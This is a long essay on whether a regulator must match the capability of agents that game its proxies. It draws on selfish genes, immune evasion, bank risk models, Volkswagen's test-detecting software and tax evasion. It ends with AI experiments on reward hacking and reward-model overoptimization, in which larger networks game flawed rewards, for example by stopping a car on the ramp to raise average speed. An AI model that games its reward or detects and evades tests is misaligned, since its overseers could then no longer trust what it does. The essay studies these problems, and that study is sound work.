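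In 1971 the biologist Egbert Leigh suggested why selfish genetic elements do not ruin organisms more often. A selfish element harms most of the other genes in the same body, so natural selection favours any of those genes that suppress it, and the other genes greatly outnumber it. Leigh called this the *parliament of genes*.

Scott and West (2019), in *Adaptation is maintained by the parliament of genes*, turned the idea into a model. They consider a selfish element that benefits by distorting some trait, such as the ratio of sons to daughters. Call it a distorter. A carrier with one copy passes it to a share (1 + t)/2 of its offspring instead of half, but has a fraction c fewer offspring. The distorter spreads if

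$$c < t(1 - c)$$

and a gene that suppresses it spreads if the cost of suppression is less than c. Suppose t is 0.5 and c is 0.2. The distorter then reaches 75% of a carrier's offspring and spreads, since 0.2 is less than 0.4. A suppressor that costs 1% of offspring will spread too. The distorter loses its advantage and disappears.

In the model, weak distorters persist because suppressing them does more harm than good, but distorters above a threshold of strength do enough harm that selection favors suppressing them. Selection on the distorters also tends to make them stronger, which pushes them over this threshold. A regulator would worry about the opposite kind of threshold, above which agents become too capable to control.

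Scott and West then drop the assumption that a suppressor is always quickly available. Let θ be the share of the genome that gains from the distortion. New distorters arise at a rate proportional to θ, and suppressors at a rate proportional to 1 − θ. A distorter of strength k is active only until its suppressor appears, so the average distortion over time is roughly

$$\frac{k\,\theta\,\rho_D}{(1-\theta)\,\rho_S}$$

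where ρ_D and ρ_S are the chances per gene and generation of producing a distorter and a suppressor. In human females, Scott and West estimate that about 4% of genes would gain from a surplus of daughters. If the two chances are equal, the average distortion is about 4% of what an unsuppressed distorter would cause. A larger genome or a higher mutation rate makes no difference, because it speeds up both sides equally.

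This is the clearest biological support for the claim that relative speed matters. If distorters arise twice as fast while suppressors arise at the same rate as before, the average damage doubles. But the regulator in this model has 24 times as many genes in which a suppressor can arise as the agent has for distorters, so the result doesn't show that rough parity would be enough. As θ approaches one half, several distorters are often active at once, and those that only a dedicated suppressor can stop do more damage than the formula predicts.

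Fruit flies provide much of the evidence. In *Drosophila simulans*, populations with stronger distorters of the sex ratio also have stronger suppression. Crossing different species can separate distorters from their suppressors and produce broods with heavily skewed sex ratios, which reveals previously hidden distorters. Scott and West cite a case in which a suppressor spread through a whole population in about five generations. *Pervasive suppressors halt the spread of selfish Segregation Distorter* (Chang, Handler and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 90 strains from a natural population of another fruit fly species and found that suppressors were widespread.

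A distorter can even supply the material for its own suppression. Tao, Masly and colleagues (2007), in *A sex-ratio Meiotic Drive System in Drosophila simulans. I*, traced one suppressor to a copy of the distorter that had inserted itself elsewhere in the genome. Because the two sequences are similar, the cell can probably recognise and destroy the distorter's messenger RNA. A regulator that can copy its defence from the attack needs to do much less searching to find one.

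Selfish genetic elements are not always suppressed. *Ancient gene drives* discusses some that may have stayed at stable frequencies in the wild for hundreds of thousands of years. Because they have neither taken over nor disappeared, something other than suppression must be limiting them.

*Enforcement Is Central to the Evolution of Cooperation* (Ågren, Davies and Foster, 2019) extends the argument from genomes to cells, societies and partnerships between species. Ågren and colleagues argue that cooperation at all these levels often relies on enforcement that is hard to detect, such as inheritance from a single parent. Most animals get their mitochondria, the parts of the cell that supply its energy, only from their mother, so the mitochondria of two parents don't compete within the offspring. Like the tortoise's shell in Ashby's comparison, this prevents the contest in advance. Critics accepted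 that enforcement is central but thought the word too broad, an objection that Ågren, Davies and Foster (2020) reject in their reply. But the breadth matters for the parity argument, because only some kinds of enforcement require a regulator to keep up with the agent.

### Populations that died before they could respond

Scott and West's average applies only if the population survives until a suppressor appears. Lyttle (1977), in *Experimental population genetics of meiotic drive systems. I*, studied fruit fly populations that might not survive, using Segregation Distorter, a group of genes that destroys rival sperm. In Lyttle's males, these genes were effectively joined to the Y chromosome, so the males fathered only sons. When they competed with normal males in population cages, they became more common until there were too few females, and the populations generally died out within about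 seven generations.

The distorting males left roughly two to four times as many successors as normal males. With a threefold advantage, a type that starts at 5% of males reaches 99% in seven generations, which leaves a population without suppressors very little time to acquire them through new mutations. The distorter was less successful against wild-type populations that already carried suppressors. The agent and the generation time were the same in both cases, but only one regulator had suppressors from the start.

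Laboratory populations that start without a powerful suppressor can also evolve suppression if they last long enough. Lyttle (1979), in *Experimental population-genetics of meiotic drive systems .2*, found that such populations accumulated many weak suppressors, and that new mutations could supply much of the variation they needed. Lyttle (1981), in *Experimental population-genetics of meiotic drive systems .3*, describes one population that escaped differently, by accumulating flies with an extra sex chromosome. In this species XXY flies are female, and about 4% of their eggs carry two X chromosomes. These eggs produce daughters even when fertilised by sperm carrying a Y. In a computer simulation, this stabilised a population at about 60% males almost regardless of how strong the distorter was.

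The same simulation suggested that strong distortion drives a population to extinction before suppressors can accumulate, while weak distortion leaves enough time for them to do so. Scott and West found that populations usually suppress strong distorters faster than weak ones. The results are compatible because Scott and West assume a large population that does not shrink. When gaming can destroy the regulator, stronger gaming increases the pressure to respond but leaves less time to do so.

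A regulator's ability to respond also declines as the damage grows. Bull (2015) notes in *Evolutionary decay and the prospects for long-term disease intervention* that a rapidly shrinking population produces fewer new mutations. A regulator that falls behind can therefore fall further behind, which is one way a gradual loss could become a collapse.

But a population close to collapse may still recover. On the Samoan island of Savai'i, a bacterium called *Wolbachia* killed so many male embryos of the blue moon butterfly that males were only about 1% of the population in 2001. A butterfly gene that suppresses the male-killing then spread, and within about ten generations males were close to 40%. The butterflies suppressed this agent even though bacteria reproduce much faster than they do.

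Bull also reviews a case in which human planners deploy the agents, although he does not describe it as proxy gaming. In the sterile insect technique, people rear huge numbers of insects, sterilise them with radiation and release them. For a wild female, a male's normal courtship is a proxy for fertility, but irradiated males court normally without being fertile. This method eradicated the screwworm, a parasitic fly, from North America. Females that could tell the males apart would have had an enormous advantage, but Bull found few documented cases of resistance.

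Programmes that release reared male insects may be the closest biological parallel to a far more capable party gaming a proxy with foresight. The regulator seldom countered them. However, the programmes relied on numbers as well as foresight, releasing enough males to overwhelm the wild ones. Many other attempts failed, for example because wild insects migrated in or the reared males could not compete.

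### Viruses and the immune system

Viruses reproduce in hours or days, while their hosts take weeks to decades. If animals had to evolve about as fast as viruses to contain them, they would have little chance of succeeding.

Nearly every cell in the body displays proteins called MHC class I, which carry fragments of what the cell is making. Immune cells called killer T cells destroy cells whose fragments look foreign. Many viruses avoid this by removing MHC class I from the surface of infected cells. But other immune cells, called natural killer cells, attack cells that lack MHC class I. Natural killer cells thus use MHC class I as a proxy for a cell's health. Some cytomegaloviruses game this proxy by making a decoy that resembles MHC class I and restrains natural killer cells.

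In some strains of mice, natural killer cells have a receptor that recognises one of these decoys and triggers an attack on the cell displaying it. This receptor closely resembles the one that the decoy exploits, and probably evolved by mutation from one like it. The defence does not last on its own. When researchers infected mice that had the receptor but lacked T cells and antibodies, viruses with an altered decoy took over within weeks. Mice with a complete immune system usually keep the infection under control.

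Most people who catch human cytomegalovirus carry it for life without serious illness, but it can kill transplant patients whose drugs suppress their immunity. Containment therefore depends on an active immune response and not just on the virus being mild.

The host can respond in time because it runs its own fast search for better antibodies, which is part of its capability as a regulator. During an infection, B cells, which make antibodies, gather in the lymph nodes and mutate their antibody genes about a million times faster than other genes mutate. Cells whose antibodies bind the pathogen more tightly get more help to survive and divide, and the cycle repeats for weeks. The host species may need thousands of years to evolve a new receptor, but B cells go through a generation in less than a day.

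Antibody selection relies on a proxy too. It favors tight binding, but an antibody can bind a virus tightly without stopping it. Much of the antibody response to HIV, for example, targets parts of the virus that can change without much harm to the virus.

HIV changes faster than the immune system's internal search can find new antibodies. The antibodies in a patient's blood typically neutralise the virus of some months earlier better than the current one. The virus also destroys the helper T cells that B cells depend on, so it weakens the regulator, the immune system, while escaping it. Without treatment, nearly everyone infected eventually develops AIDS.

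Measles and influenza both mutate quickly, but vaccines based on a measles strain from the 1950s still work, while influenza vaccines need regular updates. Mutation speed alone therefore does not explain the difference. The parts of the measles virus that antibodies recognise apparently cannot change much without making it less able to infect cells. These parts resemble a proxy with a causal tie to the goal, and antibodies have continued to recognise them for decades even though the virus evolves far faster than people do. Escaping an antibody is less like gaming a proxy than copying a self marker is, but the lesson about constraints should apply to both.

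### Cancer

A body must keep trillions of cells from dividing except when it needs them to. It uses signals that permit growth, halt it or make a damaged cell die. A mutation that stops a cell from responding to these signals gives it more descendants than its neighbours, even though the body may die as a result. This is mostly not gaming in the strict sense, because the cell disregards the signals instead of faking them. But some tumours also display PD-L1, a protein that healthy cells use to restrain T cells. Drugs that block this signal allow the immune system to attack the tumour in some patients.

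Cancer cells evolve within a person's lifetime, while the body's inherited defences cannot change in that time. These defences only partly contain cancer. About 40% of people in the United States are diagnosed with it at some point, and it causes roughly one in six deaths worldwide. Yet it is uncommon before middle age, because a cell usually needs several mutations to become cancerous and has to get past several defences. Natural selection has favoured defences that last through the reproductive years, and has had much less effect on how well they work later.

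Selection on the regulator also seems to explain why most elephants don't die young of cancer, even though they have far more cells than people and live for decades. One probable reason is that they have about 20 copies of TP53, a gene that helps to stop or kill damaged cells, while humans have one in each set of chromosomes. The defences improved as the number of agents, in this case cells, rose over evolutionary time.

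An agent that adapts faster than its regulator is also less dangerous if it has to start over each time. An ordinary cancer loses everything it has evolved when its host dies, and the next patient's cancer has to start again from normal cells. The body's defences, by contrast, retain the results of hundreds of millions of years of selection.

In transmissible cancers, living tumour cells pass from one animal to another, so the cancer does not have to start again in each host. A cancer of dogs that spreads mainly by mating has survived for thousands of years, and all its tumours descend from the cells of a single animal. It is rarely fatal in healthy adults, whose immune systems often control it. A facial cancer of Tasmanian devils, first noticed in 1996, spreads through bites, hides MHC class I from the immune system and kills almost every animal that catches it. Devil numbers have fallen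 by about 80% in the areas affected longest, although a few tumours have shrunk without treatment and there are signs that devils are evolving resistance.

An agent that can accumulate improvements across hosts is more dangerous, but it can still be contained. Cancers that spread between hosts are also rare, and outside dogs and Tasmanian devils, nearly all known examples occur in shellfish. Most vertebrates reject cells from other individuals because their MHC proteins differ, so a cell that one body accepts as its own is foreign to the next. This variety among regulators protects the population even when a cancer has evaded one member's immune system.

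### What the survivors can't show

Biologists mostly study surviving lineages, which makes containment look more reliable than it was. Suppose a new sex-ratio distorter reaches 100 isolated islands. The population dies out on 60 islands and evolves a suppressor on the other 40. If flies from the surviving populations later recolonise the empty islands, a visitor will find 100 healthy populations, all with suppressors, and containment will appear never to have failed, even though it failed on 60 islands.

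There is direct evidence that such failures happen, both in Lyttle's cages and in the wild. *A male-biased sex-distorter gene drive for the human malaria vector Anopheles gambiae* cites a crash in a wild population of the fly *Drosophila neotestacea* in Washington State, after a distorter had left it producing only females. Nobody knows how often this has happened, because an extinct local population of flies rarely leaves any trace. This makes experiments like Lyttle's valuable, because they also record the populations that die out.

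Successful gaming is also hard to see in the record. McCoy and Haig note that selection makes deception hard to detect, and that most known examples come from small animals that are easy to observe and manipulate. Once a selfish element has spread to every member of a species, biologists have no rival version to compare it with. If Keegan and Patten are right about CG, biologists could be mistaking the result of an old failure for a normal part of pregnancy.

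Selection removes regulators that fail, so survivorship both biases the data and can explain why living things have so many effective defences, even against agents that evolve much faster than their hosts. But biologists do not know what share of populations survived a new distorter, which is the figure that matters for a single population facing one.

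## Evidence from institutions

Human institutions leave better records of their failures than animal populations do. The parity argument implies that gaming should get out of control when agents have more expertise or money than the regulator, so such cases are a good test of it. This happened in all four cases below, at least for a time, but a gap in ability isn't the only possible cause. The regulator may have begun to serve the agents instead of its original goal, which economists call *regulatory capture*. Or it may have relied on a measurement that even a much less able agent could have exploited.

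How a regulator responds to new information can help tell these causes apart. A regulator that agents have merely outwitted should act once somebody shows it what they are doing, whereas a captured one will tend to ignore the evidence. Also, if gaming falls after a change in incentives or measurements, while the agents know as much as before, their expertise can't have been the whole cause.

### Banks that estimated their own risk

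Regulators require banks to finance part of their lending with shareholders' money, or *capital*, so that losses don't quickly make a bank insolvent. Banks generally prefer to hold less capital. Basel I, an international standard from 1988, set a fixed requirement for each of a few broad categories of loans. This gave banks a reason to pick the riskiest loans in a category, which earned more interest and needed no more capital. From 2007, its successor, Basel II, allowed banks to use their own statistical models to calculate the requirement. The main proxy was now the bank's estimate of the chance that a borrower would default within a year, and a lower estimate meant a lower requirement.

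The banks had a clear advantage in expertise. Many had more than 100 models with thousands of parameters, and supervisors had to approve them all. Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, checked the results using the German central bank's register of large loans. Only 45 of the 1,603 banks in their sample adopted the new model-based approach, but they made about half of the loans.

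The 45 banks switched one portfolio at a time over about five years, as supervisors approved each model. A company could therefore borrow from one bank that had switched the relevant portfolio and another that had not. Both banks estimated the company's chance of default, but only the first could reduce its required capital by estimating low. Behn and colleagues found that estimates for the same company in the same year were 22 to 29% lower when they affected capital requirements.

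Actual defaults exceeded the estimates most among the loans that banks rated safest, where a small reduction in the estimate saves the most capital.

| Bank's estimate of default risk | Actual defaults compared with estimate | Capital required per €100 of unsecured lending | Requirement based on actual defaults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | About 9 times | €1.90 | €6.10 |
| 0.1–0.4% | 4.5 times | €3.90 | €7.80 |
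| 0.4–1.1% | 2.7 times | €6.70 | €9.40 |
| Over 1.1% | 1.2 times | €13.50 | €14.30 |

Using actual defaults would have raised the total requirement for this unsecured lending by €34.7 billion, or 76%. The recession of those years doesn't explain the shortfall, because the same banks' estimates for loans still under the old rules had no such bias. The banks also charged higher interest on the loans under the new rules, which suggests they knew the risk.

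Some of the bias may have been unintentional. When several banks compete for a borrower, the bank with the most optimistic model can offer the best terms, so it tends to win the loan. But banks short of capital underestimated the risk more than others did, even for the same company, as one would expect if the incentive to save capital mattered.

Supervisors had trouble seeing the bias. Lowering the estimates for existing loans when a portfolio switched would have attracted attention, but banks did not do this, and the bias came mainly from new loans. Supervisors also examined the models one at a time and could not see the interest rates. Suppose a bank reports a default risk of 0.3% when the truth is 0.4%. With 1,000 loans, a supervisor would expect three defaults a year and see about four, which could easily be chance. With 100,000 loans, the supervisor would expect 300 and see about 400,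 which is very unlikely to be chance if the defaults are independent. Pooling data from many banks could therefore have exposed the bias even to someone who did not understand the models.

Behn and colleagues can't tell whether the supervisors were naive or captured. Large banks gained from the reform at the expense of small ones, as we would expect if the supervisors were captured. Among the banks with models, however, the larger ones underestimated default risk less.

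### A supervisor with less information

A change of supervisor provides a better test. In November 2014 the European Central Bank took over supervision of about 130 of the euro area's largest banks. Smaller banks stayed with their national authorities, under the same rules. In *Supranational Supervision*, Haselmann, Singla and Vig (2022) compared what German banks reported about the same borrowers before and after the change. They looked mainly at the *risk weight*, the percentage of a loan that counts in calculating a bank's capital requirement.

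Before the change, large banks reported risk weights 8.2 percentage points lower than small banks did for the same company, even though the large banks lost more on those loans. Afterwards, the large banks' risk weights rose by about 7 points relative to the small banks', and the difference disappeared. The rise was greater at banks whose new supervisory team had fewer members from the bank's home country. Haselmann and colleagues also considered whether national supervisors had been lenient with troubled banks to protect the local economy, but banks with high losses had received no special treatment.

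The new supervisor seems to have had less information than the old one. The large banks' estimates became more alike, and among safer loans their models got worse at identifying the companies that would default. So the information gap widened while the underestimation shrank, which is roughly the opposite of what the parity argument predicts. The new supervisor may have had other advantages, such as more authority. It may also have pushed all the estimates up without knowing which were wrong, which would correct the average but not the ranking of borrowers. Some of the risk also moved to small banks under national supervision, which took on more of the riskier lending as large banks cut theirs.

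Capture overlaps somewhat with capability. A rich bank can spend more on winning over its supervisor, and persuasion also saved the chief executive in Moldoveanu's example. But the remedy here was to put more distance between the supervisor and the banks, which didn't require anyone to match the banks' skill at modelling.

In a later review, *Model-Based Capital Regulation*, Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2025) favour simpler measures such as the leverage ratio, which compares a bank's capital with its total assets. A bank cannot lower its leverage requirement by underestimating risk, but the requirement, like Basel I, gives the bank a reason to choose riskier loans.

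### Auditors who worked for the polluter

Changing who pays and checks the people doing the measuring can reduce gaming even if nobody's expertise changes. Since 1996, the most polluting plants in the Indian state of Gujarat have had to submit a yearly environmental audit, but each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state's pollution regulator to test a different arrangement. They took 473 plants and changed the rules for a random half of them over two years:

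- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, which covered the cost of an average audit. Other plants paid about 24,000 rupees, usually too little to pay for the measurements.
- Independent engineers repeated 20% of the auditors' readings, chosen at random, without warning the plants.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to the engineers'.

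Late in the trial, the engineers also made unannounced visits to plants under the old rules. Auditors had reported that 7% of those plants exceeded the limit for particles in the air, but 59% of the engineers' readings were above it. Auditors often reported a figure just below the limit, which was presumably less conspicuous than a very low one. Across all pollutants, 29% of the auditors' readings under the old rules falsely showed that a plant complied. The new rules cut these false reports by about 80%.

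Several audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once, including 15 in the second year, and they reported more honestly under the new ones, so they already had the skill to measure pollution. The plants responded by cutting pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, with most of the reduction at the dirtiest plants. Those plants had the most to fear from accurate reports because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for them. In the year before the trial, it had cut off the utilities of about 10% of the plants. The regulator was therefore willing to act on evidence, but the plants had captured its auditors.

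The trial introduced the changes together, so it can't show how much each one contributed. The repeat visits also narrowed the capability gap a little, if capability includes information, because they gave the regulator information it had lacked. The auditors still cheated to some extent under the new rules, with 39% of their particle readings falling just below the limit, compared with 14% of the engineers'. Two years may also have been too short for the plants to find other methods, such as bribing the engineers.

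### A test that software could recognise

Volkswagen exploited a fixed laboratory test. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) limits how much nitrogen oxide, an air pollutant, a diesel car may emit. According to the EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, the company installed software that detected the official test and turned the emissions controls fully on only during the test. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the limit. The software used the position of the steering wheel, the car's speed, the air pressure and how long the engine had been running, according to the EPA's description quoted in Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests*. Cars from model years 2009 to 2015 had the software, according to the California Air Resources Board's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*.

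A small team at West Virginia University exposed the cars without looking for fraud. Thiruvengadam (2019), a member of the team, explains that the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation, wanted to show European lawmakers that diesel cars could be clean, so it asked for tests of diesels sold in the United States. In spring 2013 the team tested three cars in the laboratory and on the road. On the road, one Volkswagen exceeded the emissions limit by a factor of 15 to 35 and another by 5 to 20 (WVU Today, *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles*, 2015). The third car, a BMW, met the limit on average (CarAdvice, *How a university team revealed Volkswagen’s emissions testing defeat device in 2014*).

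Volkswagen had far more money and engineers than the team, but the team only had to measure the cars in conditions that the software did not identify as a test. It did not need to understand the software or even suspect that it existed. The team reported its results in May 2014, but the explanation came only in September 2015, when Volkswagen's engineers admitted the deception to California's regulator. The EPA announced the violations two weeks later, so it seems to have been fooled by the company rather than captured by it. It might have been more suspicious, though, since researchers from the same university had helped to expose similar devices in 1998.

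European authorities had less excuse. The European Commission's research centre began measuring car emissions on the road in 2007. Agence Europe's *VW scandal JRC remit not to check if vehicles tested were rigged* reports that the centre found 12 vehicles emitting four to seven times the European limit, and sometimes 14 times. The centre knew that software for rigging tests existed, but its job was to develop test methods, not to check whether cars complied. A European Parliament inquiry later concluded that the Commission and the member states had known of the gap between laboratory and road emissions for more than a decade. L24's *Car emissions MEPs urge EU Commission and member states to clean up* reports that no national authority had searched for the software.

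Officials had generally blamed the gap on an unrealistic test and on carmakers who tuned their cars to pass it. They therefore knew the proxy had drifted from the goal, yet did little about it for years. The reason may have been regulatory capture, or that nobody had the job of acting on what the researchers found. The problem probably went well beyond Volkswagen. The ICCT later reviewed tests of European diesels built before road testing became part of the approval process in 2017, and found suspicious emissions in at least 77% of them.

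### Tax audits that missed the richest

A regulator's records can understate gaming if agents hide it from the regulator. The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) audits a random sample of taxpayers to estimate how much income people leave off their returns. Guyton, Langetieg and colleagues (2025), in *Tax Evasion at the Top of the Income Distribution*, pooled 105,167 of these audits for the tax years 2006 to 2013. Auditors found that people at most income levels had left out about 4 to 5% of their true income, but that the top 0.01% had left out only 0.6%. The lower figure may reflect income that the auditors failed to find rather than more honest reporting.

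The IRS also audits people it has reason to suspect, and these audits covered about 17% of the top 0.01% each year. They alone found unpaid tax equal to 1.2% of what the whole group owed, which contradicts the random audits' estimate of less than 0.05%.

The random audits missed nearly all evasion through foreign accounts. From 2009, the IRS allowed people to disclose hidden accounts, pay penalties and avoid prosecution. Random auditors had checked 98 of these people for undeclared foreign accounts before they came forward, and had flagged fewer than five. The sample is small, but people on Guyton and colleagues' lists of likely offshore evaders made up almost 7% of the top 0.01%.

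The random audits also missed much of the evasion through private businesses whose profits count as their owners' personal income. Such businesses supply up to about 45% of the income that the highest earners report. Auditors examining an owner's return rarely examined the business's own return. When the IRS audited a random sample of 4,515 businesses of one common type, for 2003 and 2004, it found they had failed to report 19.5% of their net income. These examiners came from the same division as the auditors of owners' returns and followed routine procedures, so ordinary examiners could find a good deal of the evasion if they looked at the right return.

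Expertise and money matter more for complicated partnerships and foreign accounts. In 78% of the 178 prosecutions for offshore evasion that Guyton and colleagues reviewed, the taxpayer had used at least one intermediary, such as a shell company or a trust. They suggest that hiding income well has a fixed cost, which only rich people find worth paying. If the fees were $50,000, hiding income would make no sense for someone evading $5,000 in tax, but it might for someone evading $1 million. The IRS also audits rich people more often, which gives them a further reason to pay for concealment. But the IRS has limited resources, and between 2011 and 2019 the share of these private businesses that it audited fell by more than 80%, to about one in 2,000.

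The US government made progress against offshore tax evasion by getting information from banks. It took legal action against several foreign banks, which handed over records of their American customers, and since 2014 foreign banks have had to report such accounts. Reports from third parties also explain why few people evade tax on wages. Employers withhold the tax and report wages to the IRS, so the IRS has the figure no matter how clever the employee is. The IRS estimates that people fail to report about 1% of this income, compared with 63% of income about which it gets little or no outside information.

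The tax system survived the failure to detect evasion at the top. Guyton and colleagues estimate that the evasion the random audits missed adds between 11% and 29% to total unreported income. But the corrections raise the share attributed to the top 1% of earners by 9 to 33 percentage points, from 11.4% in the random audits.

### Criteria that agents can't see in advance

Volkswagen's trick depended on knowing the test procedure in advance. Criteria are harder to game if they stay hidden, or exist only in a judge's mind, until judgement, but as Haig noted, secrecy also makes it easier for the judge to be corrupt.

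If nobody can state the criteria beforehand, it is hard to show afterwards that the judge ignored them. The judge can then decide on a whim, favour friends or take bribes. Agents may also try to please the judge instead of doing good work. Bank supervision may be an example of this problem. National supervisors had considerable discretion over which models to accept, and under them the large banks were able to report lower risk figures for the same borrowers.

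A regulator can avoid some of the drawbacks of secrecy by publishing its standards and hiding only when and where it will check them. The auditors in Gujarat knew the pollution limits and knew that engineers would repeat one reading in five, but not which ones. Anyone could later compare an auditor's reading with the engineer's, so the engineers had less room for arbitrary judgement than a judge with secret criteria.

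Selecting agents unpredictably is not enough if they can predict what the regulator will examine. In the IRS's random audits, auditors followed standard procedures that seldom covered the accounts of a private business, so an owner who hid income there was fairly safe even if selected.

### How far these cases reach

These gaps in ability were narrow compared with the one people fear between humans and advanced AI. A bank knows its borrowers better than its supervisor does, and a carmaker has more engineers than a university. But people on both sides think at about the same speed and can usually understand each other's methods once they see them. The agents also changed their methods slowly. Volkswagen used the same kind of software for years, which gave outsiders plenty of time to find it.

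The agents in these cases also relied on people who could expose them. Volkswagen engineers confessed, and leaked records from HSBC's Swiss bank have helped researchers measure hidden wealth in Scandinavia. An agent that needs no human accomplices would not have this weakness. None of these agents could put themselves beyond the reach of the state, either. US prosecutors could charge tax evaders, and Gujarat's regulator could have a plant's electricity cut off, so the penalties that the economic theory of deterrence relies on could be imposed.

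The choice of cases could mislead in either direction. Gaming did serious damage in all of them, so they make regulators look worse than they are on average. But the gaming was also discovered in every case, and the most successful gaming may never be discovered.

Within these limits, the cases are evidence against the idea that a regulator must match its agents' expertise. More distant supervisors had less information but still reduced the bias in banks' estimates, and Gujarat's auditors became more honest without learning anything new. But these remedies worked on people who cared about their pay or feared a stricter supervisor. The road tests worked because the agent had not prepared for them. Volkswagen's software could detect a laboratory test but not an emissions measurement on an ordinary drive. If it could have detected both, the cars could have passed on the road too.

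## Experiments that strengthen the agent against a fixed proxy

AI researchers can strengthen an agent in measured steps while keeping the proxy fixed, which nobody can do with a bank or an embryo. They give a model a proxy to maximize, measure the goal separately, and record how far the proxy and the goal diverge as the model grows, trains for longer or searches more widely.

Most of these experiments use *reinforcement learning*, in which a model tries actions, receives a numerical reward and becomes more likely to repeat the actions that earned it. The reward is the proxy, and its designers are the regulator. AI researchers usually call gaming by such a model *reward hacking*.

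### Flawed rewards in simulations

*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) used four simulations: highway traffic, an epidemic, the Atari game Riverraid, and a diabetic patient who needs insulin. The researchers wrote nine flawed rewards, each paired with a "true" reward for what the designer wanted. They trained neural networks on the flawed rewards and scored them on the true ones. In the main test, they made the networks 100 to 10,000 times larger.

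| Simulation | Flaw in the proxy | Did the true reward fall as networks grew? |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for acceleration | No |
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for changing lanes | Yes, abruptly |
| Traffic | Average speed in place of commuting time | Yes, abruptly |
| Traffic | Speed measured only near a merge | Yes, abruptly |
| Epidemic | Too small a penalty for illness | No |
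| Epidemic | Political cost left out | Yes, abruptly |
| Riverraid | Too little weight on movement | No |
| Riverraid | Penalty for shooting | No |
| Insulin | Health risk in place of cost | Yes, but not abruptly |

The true reward fell in five of the nine cases. In four of them it dropped suddenly at a particular size, as the network switched to a different strategy. Pan and colleagues call this a *phase transition*.

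In one traffic case, the network controlled a car that had to join a highway. The designer wanted short commutes, but the proxy was average speed. Small networks merged the car into traffic, which slowed the other cars slightly, while large networks stopped it on the ramp. Suppose there are 19 other cars. If the car merges and everyone slows to 25 metres a second, the average speed is 25. If it stays on the ramp at zero and the others drive at 30, the average is 28.5, even though one car never finishes its commute. The change in behaviour was presumably abrupt because there is no useful strategy halfway between the two.

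These phase transitions are the most direct early evidence that gaming can have a threshold. But three of the four come from the same traffic simulator, so they are hardly independent. The experiments also never varied the regulator's ability. The critical size is therefore the size at which a network could find and carry out a particular trick, and it may be a poor guide to when a regulator could no longer keep up.

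Whether two of the five results count as failures depends on the goal Pan and colleagues chose. In the epidemic case, larger networks imposed restrictions earlier, which kept both intensive-care use and average restrictions low. Pan and colleagues counted this as a failure because restrictions are unpopular when few people are visibly ill. In the insulin case, larger networks did more to prevent dangerously low blood sugar, but their extra insulin cost more than it saved, even though avoiding one emergency visit paid for about 4,200 units at the prices used. A patient who could afford the larger networks' treatment might still prefer it.

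A stronger agent sometimes did better on the goal. In Riverraid, the goal was a high score, but the proxy rewarded surviving while shooting as little as possible. Larger networks flew more skilfully and survived longer, which also earned them points.

Pan and colleagues strengthened the agent in other ways. In Riverraid, where larger networks did no harm, longer training first raised the true reward and then lowered it. In traffic, finer control over acceleration left the proxy about the same but reduced the true reward. More testing for infection, which gave the agent better information about the epidemic, slightly reduced the true reward. All the phase transitions they report occurred when they varied network size.

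In most cases the proxy and the true reward were positively correlated, even where gaming occurred. This supports Baker's argument about pay that a proxy isn't safe to reward just because it correlates with the true objective.

They also tested whether a regulator that cannot see the true reward could detect the bad networks by comparing their actions with those of a smaller, trusted network. Each of the three detectors did worse than guessing, or only slightly better, on at least one of the five tasks. On every task, one of the three ranked a bad network as more suspicious than a good one at least 71% of the time, but a regulator would not know in advance which one to use.

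### The overoptimization curve

A *reward model* is trained to predict which of two answers a person would prefer. Developers use its score as a proxy for human judgement. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured what happens as a language model optimizes this proxy harder. Human judgements are expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people and treated its score as the true one. They then trained other reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to imitate its judgements and serve as proxies.

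The simplest way to optimize against a reward model is *best-of-n sampling*. The language model writes n answers, and the one with the highest proxy score wins. Gao and colleagues measure the effect by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is a measure of how far the distribution of chosen answers has moved from that of the starting model. For best-of-n sampling it is

$$\text{KL} = \ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

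With d as the square root of this divergence, they found that the true score follows

$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d)$$

where α and β are constants for a given reward model. The slope of this curve is α − 2βd, so the score peaks where that is zero, at d = α/(2β), and its height there is α²/(4β). The whole gain is gone at d = α/β, twice as far out.

The table shows the results for the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.25. The second column gives the optimization power on the proxy in bits, which is log₂ n for best-of-n sampling.

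| Answers sampled (n) | Bits | Distance (d) | True score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 3.3 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 147 | 7.2 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 10.0 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 15.9 | 3.16 | 0.66 |
| 24 million | 24.5 | 4.00 | 0 |

The decline past the peak is gradual, and the agent has to search about 400 times as much to lose a third of the gain. This result is well tested for this set-up, because Gao and colleagues chose the formula from data with up to 1,000 samples and it then correctly predicted the scores for up to 60,000.

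The smooth curve is an average over many questions, and results on single questions are erratic. One question was a riddle about what is full of holes but still holds water. Among 10 answers, the proxy scored a sponge highest. Among 100, the top answer was a tornado, which had a much higher proxy score and a much lower true score than the sponge. Among 30,000, it was a pothole, whose true score was slightly better than the sponge's.

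Reinforcement learning produced a similar rise and fall, described by the formula R(d) = d(α − β ln d). *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that this formula also fits results from methods that train a language model on people's preferences without a separate reward model.

Gao and colleagues varied the strength of the regulator and of the agent separately. Larger reward models, which are stronger regulators, moved the peak higher and further out, with no sudden change. More training data also helped. But reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance, whatever their size, so if there was a threshold in these experiments, it was in the amount of training data the regulator needed to be useful.

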